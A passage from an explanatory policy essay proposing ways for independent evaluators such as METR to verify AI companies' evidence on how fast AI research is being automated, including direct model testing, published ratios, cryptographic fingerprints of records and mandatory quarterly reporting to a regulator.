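- **Test the models directly.** Evaluators would run their own unpublished tasks on unreleased models, using the company's machines.
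- **Publish ratios.** If the pace in 2024 counts as 100 and the current pace as 190, the public learns how much it has risen but not what raised it.
- **Fix the records.** Every quarter, the company would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files but does not reveal their contents. A later evaluator could then confirm that the records were the original ones.
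- **Repeat the analysis.** A second group, with no part in the first assessment, would work from the same files.

Anthropic's objection that details could help competitors would be weak for a ratio, since METR's estimate of about two is already public. The objection would be stronger if evaluators published which kinds of research had sped up most. They could seal those findings for a year or two, until the methods were less valuable.

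METR already does part of this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to assess each company regularly and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. A combined figure reveals less about any one company, but there are so few leading companies that competitors might still guess which one was behind a change.

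Companies can still refuse to share the relevant evidence. According to Mother Jones, six people from METR are to get "employee-like" access to Anthropic's offices and researchers, but such arrangements depend on company policy and fall far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It adds that early transparency laws do not focus on indicators of this automation. A law could require the leading companies to report a few of these indicators to a regulator every quarter, including unwelcome figures that they could omit from voluntary reports.
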